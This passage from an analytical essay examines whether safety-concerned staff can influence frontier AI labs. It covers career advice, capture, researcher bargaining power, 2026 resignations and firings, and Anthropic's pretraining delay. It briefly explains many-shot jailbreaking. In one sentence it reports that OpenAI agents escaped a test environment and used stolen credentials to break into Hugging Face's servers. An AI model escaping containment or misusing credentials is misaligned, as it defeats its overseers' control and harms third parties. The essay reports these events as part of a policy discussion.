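Joseph was more willing to defend capabilities work for its direct effects. He said that a lot of safety research depends on capable models. For example, Anthropic's safety researchers studied many-shot jailbreaking, which gets a model to misbehave by filling a very long prompt with examples. They could do this only because they had models that could read prompts that long. He also thought that a lab at the frontier could show others how to release models responsibly. He doubted that competitors would all slow down and become more cautious if Anthropic dissolved and its staff joined them.

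Wiblin asked why researchers needed new models when they still had so much to learn from existing ones. Joseph agreed that they had plenty to do, but he expected safety work to become better targeted as general AI got closer. He therefore wanted Anthropic to be at the frontier then.

Joseph's argument defends capabilities work, but not really seeking a senior job to gain influence. If making Anthropic's models better is good for the world, an engineer who never influences a decision is still doing good. The argument gives someone who doubts that premise no reason to think they could change the company after a few promotions. When he disagrees with something Anthropic is doing, he would write a document for whoever is responsible and discuss it with them. He sees little point in refusing to take part, since someone else would do the work. His influence therefore depends on persuasion, and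 he seems to rely little on bargaining power.

Before the release of Claude 3 Opus, Joseph's team ran into serious problems and could not spare anyone for a critical research project. He asked Ethan Perez, one of Anthropic's safety leads, for help, and Perez and most of his team worked on the project for the next two weeks. Joseph found this especially reassuring and concluded that the safety researchers also considered it critical to stay at the frontier. He may be right, but Rogero could cite the same two weeks as an example of a lab moving its safety staff to capabilities work under high pressure.

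Carlsmith is a more surprising defender, because he shares most of the critics' fears. He puts the probability that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He nevertheless took a job at Anthropic in November 2025, helping to write Claude's constitution, which describes the character and behaviour the company wants its models to have.

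He thinks frontier labs are unusually well placed to do some useful things, such as share evidence of danger, do safety research on the most advanced models and support good regulation. He thinks Anthropic is likely enough to do them that it is probably good for the world overall, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He concedes a good deal to Rogero in being wary of relying on Anthropic to do these things when they would seriously damage its business.

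Carlsmith thinks a person can do good inside a harmful institution if their own work pushes in a better direction, so the decision doesn't depend on whether Anthropic is good overall. This may hold for someone writing Claude's constitution, but it is much harder to apply to pretraining, where doing the job well advances the capabilities that worry him. His argument therefore gives little support to people who want to rise through capabilities work.

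The researcher who was about to join a safety team likewise considered only safety jobs. Labs offer safety researchers advanced models, plenty of computing power and a short route from discovery to product, because a manager inside the company is responsible for persuading decision-makers to use their findings. But many people already want these jobs, research freedom is limited, and a lab may use the work for publicity. The researcher expected that one person could shift their own team's views but would find it much harder to change the whole organisation's. These jobs offer influence mainly through useful research, which a person can produce without high rank.

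Some of Carlsmith's readers thought he had written a convincing case against his own decision. A more specific criticism was that he should not accept equity while helping to judge whether Claude's character is safe, since he could lose a great deal of money by concluding that it is not. Carlsmith plans to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the equity lose value. That should make it easier for him to speak up, but he recognises that the equity may still distort his incentives.

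### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

When 80,000 Hours first published its career guide in June 2023, it listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance, security and standards as one of the main advantages of working there. It told readers they probably would not influence many specific decisions unless they were very senior or could become so. That exception left some room for the argument that a senior job gives influence over safety.

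Events at OpenAI over the following year made 80,000 Hours more concerned, and it substantially rewrote the guide in August 2024. The new version no longer lists shaping the lab as an advantage, and it adds the drawback that financial and social incentives can make it harder to think objectively about risks. 80,000 Hours now says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there, though it can be a bonus for someone who expects to do good in other ways.

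The organisation also became stricter about which lab jobs people should take. In 2023 it thought that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would not be harmful, and it advised caution about a few kinds of work, such as marketing, fundraising and making large training runs more efficient. In 2024 it recommended avoiding the vast majority of jobs at frontier labs, including design and operations, unless the applicant had great confidence in the company's leaders and structures. It also rejected the defence that someone else would do the work anyway, because a job offer is evidence that the applicant would do it better than the next candidate. It still recommended some safety, governance and security jobs.

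In both versions, 80,000 Hours was less worried than the critics that working at a lab would change people's views. It thought a complete reversal was unlikely because the leading labs were themselves concerned about risk, but it still told readers to take the possibility seriously.

By March 2026 the organisation had made only light edits, such as a passage on OpenAI's legal fight to end the non-profit's direct control, and had not changed its advice on influence. It has ties to the industry through Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. She owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Such ties would be more likely to make an adviser too generous to the labs than too harsh.

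### Telling capture from learning

An employee may become less worried because of new evidence. Lab staff see unreleased models, test results and internal arguments that outsiders don't. If these show that AI is easier to control than the staff had feared, they should worry less. For this reason, Carlsmith refused to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues'.

Expert 4's story suggests one way to tell the difference: asking whether the person's earlier self would have accepted the argument that changed their mind. Memory is a poor guide, so this requires a written record of their views from before they joined. Carlsmith has published a detailed one. If he later decides that the risk is only 2 per cent, readers can ask what persuaded him and whether independent researchers find it persuasive too.

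In most cases there is far less evidence. Joseph, for example, joined OpenAI to work on safety and moved to Anthropic after eight months, when all of OpenAI's safety team leads left. At Anthropic, he found that his comparative advantage was making model training more efficient. This is a reasonable explanation for his move into capabilities work, but a captured person would probably have a reasonable explanation too.

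People can also check their own forecasts for signs that they expect to become biased. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent but expects that, after three years at a lab, they will on average put it at 10 per cent. If they expected only evidence to change their estimate, the possible rises and falls would balance out and the average would still be 20 per cent. They should therefore either lower their estimate now or admit that they expect the job to distort their judgement.

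This test is harder to apply to a group. If 50 recruits all become less worried, they may have seen the same good news about a new safety technique. It would be fairer to compare them with people who were equally worried at the start and saw the same results without working for the lab, such as outside evaluators with access to its models. If only the employees became less worried, capture would be the more likely explanation, although evaluators also have an interest in believing that the risks are serious.

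Researchers could also study former employees, who keep what they learned but lose the salary and the daily company of colleagues. If their worries tend to return after they sell their shares, the evidence they saw was probably not what had reassured them. Researchers would have to focus on people who left for unrelated reasons, such as a family move, since those who resign in protest were already worried. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety after three years of research there and at OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Coxon's resignation shows that working at a lab does not reassure everyone, but one case can't show how many of Coxon's colleagues were reassured.

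Someone about to join a lab could make it easier to tell later whether the lab has changed them by writing down what evidence would change their mind and what the company would have to do to make them quit. A friend with no stake in the lab could keep the list and bring it up every year. Carlsmith has already published one such condition. If he cannot do roughly the public writing he wants to do, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

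## Researchers' bargaining power and resignations in 2026

A threat to leave, such as Carlsmith's, puts pressure on a lab only if the departure would hurt it. By 2026, some researchers could hurt a lab badly by leaving. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Axios, 2 October) that a small group of elite researchers had extraordinary influence inside OpenAI and other leading companies. Her report is the strongest recent evidence that non-executives can change what a frontier lab does.

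### What researchers won

In the clearest example, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that the company's top-donating employees had already given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, and to groups backing him. Bores supported states' right to pass AI safety laws, and Brockman wanted him to lose his June primary.

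Researchers and other employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

These researchers have influence because they are few and labs can't build better models without them. In 2025, competition for the most sought-after people pushed their pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. When one of them leaves for a competitor, the lab loses their work and the competitor gains it. One OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers.

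This kind of power depends much less on rank than on being exceptionally good at work the lab badly needs, which is often capabilities work. A scientist who manages nobody can have much more of it than a vice-president whom the company could easily replace. People who want this influence don't have to wait for a promotion, but their work still speeds up AI.

Researchers also have more bargaining power when many of them want the same thing. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back. They are less likely to agree on how much testing a model needs, so fewer would probably threaten to quit over it.

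### Other explanations for the change

OpenAI disputes that its researchers set its policy. A spokesperson told Curi that the company has a lot of internal debate, but its positions ultimately follow from what it sees in its technology and how quickly that technology is advancing. Curi's sources also said executives had adapted as the political backlash against AI grew and safety incidents drew more scrutiny. Once some regulation seemed inevitable, companies concentrated on shaping the rules in their favour.

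The last-minute support for the California bill fits this explanation well, because a company gains little by fighting a bill it expects to pass. Brockman's cancelled donation is better evidence of staff influence, since researchers had criticised that group, but he may have decided that the donation had become a political liability.

The explanations can also be true together. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An incident like that strengthens researchers' argument and gives executives a reason to accept it.

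Some of the people describing the researchers' power also had reasons to exaggerate it. Employees may enjoy taking credit for a policy change. A source close to the Trump administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, but was complaining that the company no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner.

All the policy changes in Curi's report concern politics or dealings with government. A lab can endorse a bill without delaying a product or giving up computing power, so researchers should find it easier to influence lobbying than training or release. Lobbying can still affect training later if a law forces labs to let auditors examine their models. But Curi gives no example of researchers stopping a training run or postponing a release.

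More than 1,000 lab employees backed the "pacing the frontier" petition, which came closer to the subject of training. The petition shares its slogan with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. It is therefore hard to tell how far the employees were pushing their chief executives and how far they were agreeing with them. Signing a petition also does much less harm to an employer than resigning does.

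### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, the day before Axios published its report, OpenAI said it had fired three members of its safety staff for mishandling sensitive information. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the weeks before, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were researchers who had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

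Each gave a different account of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak said the company told him orally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

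In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking to *The Information*, a news site, concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its new Astra model. They also denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety evaluators work inside the company.

OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations of its rules on handling information. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

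OpenAI has not disclosed the details outsiders would need to judge between these accounts. The company may have had good grounds, but its staff may still have become more cautious because they saw three outspoken colleagues lose their jobs and heard only a general explanation. According to the letter, current employees are afraid to speak up.

The dismissals also suggest that some staff at a lab have more bargaining power than others. Losing a safety researcher may make an accident more likely, but the company can probably still finish its next model on time. Suddenly losing three leading pretraining researchers would be much harder to manage. This is an inference from the jobs held by the three people dismissed, and OpenAI might have fired anyone for the same conduct.

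### Leaving as a way to influence a lab

Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly attacked its safety practices. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that within days his resignation post had more than 100 million views and three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate had backed the same bill. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that lawmakers were calling for new rules after he spoke out. Coxon was due to testify in early October before New York's city council, which was considering its own AI bills, at the request of its speaker, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

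Coxon reached all these people without ever holding a senior post. His three years of pretraining work at Anthropic and OpenAI probably helped, because they gave the public reason to think he knew his subject. A defender of capabilities jobs could count that as a benefit of taking one, though a person can use it only once, and few resignations attract nearly this much attention. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier but wrote at length about the decision only after Coxon resigned.

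The political results are also less certain than the publicity. Congress already had the Hugging Face break-in to worry about, so Coxon may have hastened a reaction that was coming anyway. At the end of November, Dario Amodei was still offering an early outline of possible federal AI legislation.

Several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed his concerns while keeping their jobs, which Curi calls a remarkable show of solidarity within the company. Evan Hubinger, who had been Benton's manager at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10 per cent. Their support made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee. Departures and internal dissent can work better together, because if everyone who shared Coxon's fears had already left, nobody at Anthropic could have confirmed them.

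Benton chose a quieter way to keep working on AI safety and took a job at METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. On this view, a more careful person in a senior job would face much the same pressure. Benton thinks politicians will not restrain AI development while outsiders can't see what is happening at the frontier, and hopes that independent checks will change companies' incentives. An evaluator has no authority to stop a training run, but can tell the public about a danger without first persuading people inside the lab.

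In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who prioritise safety to leave the frontier labs. If many left together, labs would lose skilled staff and find it harder to present themselves as responsible. But labs could replace a small number of people, and the remaining staff would on average be less concerned about safety.

### The replies of those who stayed

Benton has friends who do safety research at AI companies and feel that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may be taking part in enormous harm if they continue. Many of Benton's former colleagues at Anthropic are terrified by the risks of the systems they are building, so they evidently stay for reasons other than feeling reassured by the job.

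The risk of being replaced by someone less conscientious is a weaker argument for influence than it looks. A lab that can easily replace a researcher loses little when they leave, so it has little reason to give in when they threaten to. A researcher who is hard to replace has bargaining power, but their leaving would also slow the lab down. A less conscientious replacement matters most in jobs where conscience affects the work, such as deciding whether a worrying test result needs further investigation. It matters less for an engineer who would write much the same training code as the next candidate.

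When Anderson Cooper asked Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, in September whether he believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei insisted that Coxon's warning was not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately, according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, a critical LessWrong post (So8res, 2026).

Amodei gave a fuller defence two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it, so a careful lab can reduce the risk from the whole industry by developing safety methods that others adopt and setting an example they have to match. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

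Competition for staff is an important part of Amodei's argument. He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a sought-after candidate with two job offers can influence a lab without working there. However, he does not name the practice, which makes the claim hard to check, and he has an interest in believing that his company improves its competitors.

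### Anthropic's promise to pause

Habryka was worried about relying on trust in Anthropic's leaders. A binding promise would reduce the need for that trust, and the company's 2023 promise to pause training came close to one. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that a company that holds back alone lets less responsible ones get ahead.

That may be true, but it was also true in 2023. A promise to pause without waiting for competitors matters most when a pause would put the company behind. By dropping it for competitive reasons, Anthropic showed that the promise could not be relied on in that situation.

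Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to research training models to use computers, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and left in the summer of 2026. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how the company's strategy changed. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to see it as desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves.

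In the letter, Zarkesh describes Anthropic's leaders as altruistic and sees this as part of the problem, because people who trust their own company more than its competitors have a strong altruistic reason to keep it ahead. They can then justify compromises on safety as necessary for staying at the frontier. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much justification any decision seemed to need if it might make Anthropic fall behind.

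The letter also complicates Expert 11's hope that someone inside a lab could help it trust its rivals. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has an incentive to stay pessimistic about its competitors, since its case for racing weakens if they share its concerns, and that this makes it harder for the company to accept an agreement to slow down. OpenAI had recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text and which labs usually keep private. Zarkesh saw this as an act of good faith that could help labs agree on a shared pace, but acknowledged that OpenAI might also expect to benefit from such a measure.

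Zarkesh became fully aware of this bias only after leaving, which fits the earlier worries about capture. But over the following months Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, and so may also have drifted towards the views of a new social circle.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), in a passage quoted in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams such as pretraining to projects including alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model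 pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). In 2024, Perez's team had moved the other way to help finish Claude 3 Opus.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months means three, the delay is nearly half of such a lead. It is between 12 and 23 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese labs. Anthropic could lose less than six weeks, since it may use the time to prepare a more efficient training run.

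There is no direct evidence that staff caused this delay. Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic acted proactively to hold itself to a higher standard. He published his first call for a slower pace within days of Coxon's resignation, but he attributed his change of mind partly to how fast AI had advanced since the summer. In a letter, Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for the delay and does not attribute it to employee pressure.

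Staff could still have influenced it indirectly. A chief executive who believes that responsible practices attract the best researchers has a reason to slow down before anyone threatens to quit. Such influence leaves no public trace, so outsiders can't distinguish it from Amodei's own convictions.

Anthropic may also have had commercial motives for the delay. Karpf pointed out in September that Anthropic was calling for a slowdown while it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has less to fear from a slowdown that others join. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, eleven days before it announced the delay. But the delay was unilateral, so it gave competitors a chance to catch up.

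Whatever his motives, Amodei could delay the run because he had formal authority over it. He lacked that authority as a vice-president at OpenAI and gained it by leaving to found Anthropic. His employees have less protection if he changes his mind, because Anthropic no longer has a unilateral commitment to pause. It must first decide in January whether its security and alignment have improved enough to begin the run.
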